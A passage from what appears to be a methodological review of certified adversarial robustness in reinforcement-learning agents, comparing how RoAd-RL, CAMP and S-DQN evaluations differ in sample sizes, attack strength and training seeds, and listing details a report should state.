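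*RoAd-RL* comes closest to an outside test, but it applies Gaussian noise and median smoothing only at test time, the practice that Sun and colleagues set out to replace. Its sample sizes are a useful model. For each budget, it runs 40 episodes on each of three random seeds, or 120 in total, compared with five episodes for each attacked S-DQN score.

CAMP doesn't show whether the gap has closed either, because Wang and colleagues certify the mean reward in one-point Pong, while Sun and colleagues certify a percentile in the full game. Their episode budgets overlap, so running both agents on the same version of Pong would give a direct comparison.

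Results from a single training run can be misleading even when the evaluation is large. Ahmed trained the best team of robots with three seeds, and the lowest success rates under attack were 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2%. Restarting PGD from five random points and keeping the lowest result cut success rates by a further 3 to 8 points. A difference of that size in attack strength could have hidden the final agent's lead over adversarial training alone, which was 3.3 points at a budget of 0.20 and 7.5 at 0.30.

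### What a report should state

With the following details, a reader could repeat the checks above:

- The raw score in every environment, next to the score of the best constant action or, for a robot, of standing still.
- Clean, attacked and certified results for the same agent, with the number of noisy copies used in each.
- The attack budget and the certified budget in the same norm, per step and per episode, along with the pixel scale, frame size and number of frames per input.
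- The noise level for each agent, including the baselines, and whether the agent trained with it.
- Whether a reward bound covers the mean or a percentile, how many episodes support it, and whether its confidence level applies to one step or to the whole game.
- The lowest score under any attack in each environment, with the number of gradient steps, restarts and noise samples per gradient.
- The number of training runs, their spread, and how the authors chose the agent they report.
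- Results for a recent agent without noise at the same budgets, including small ones.
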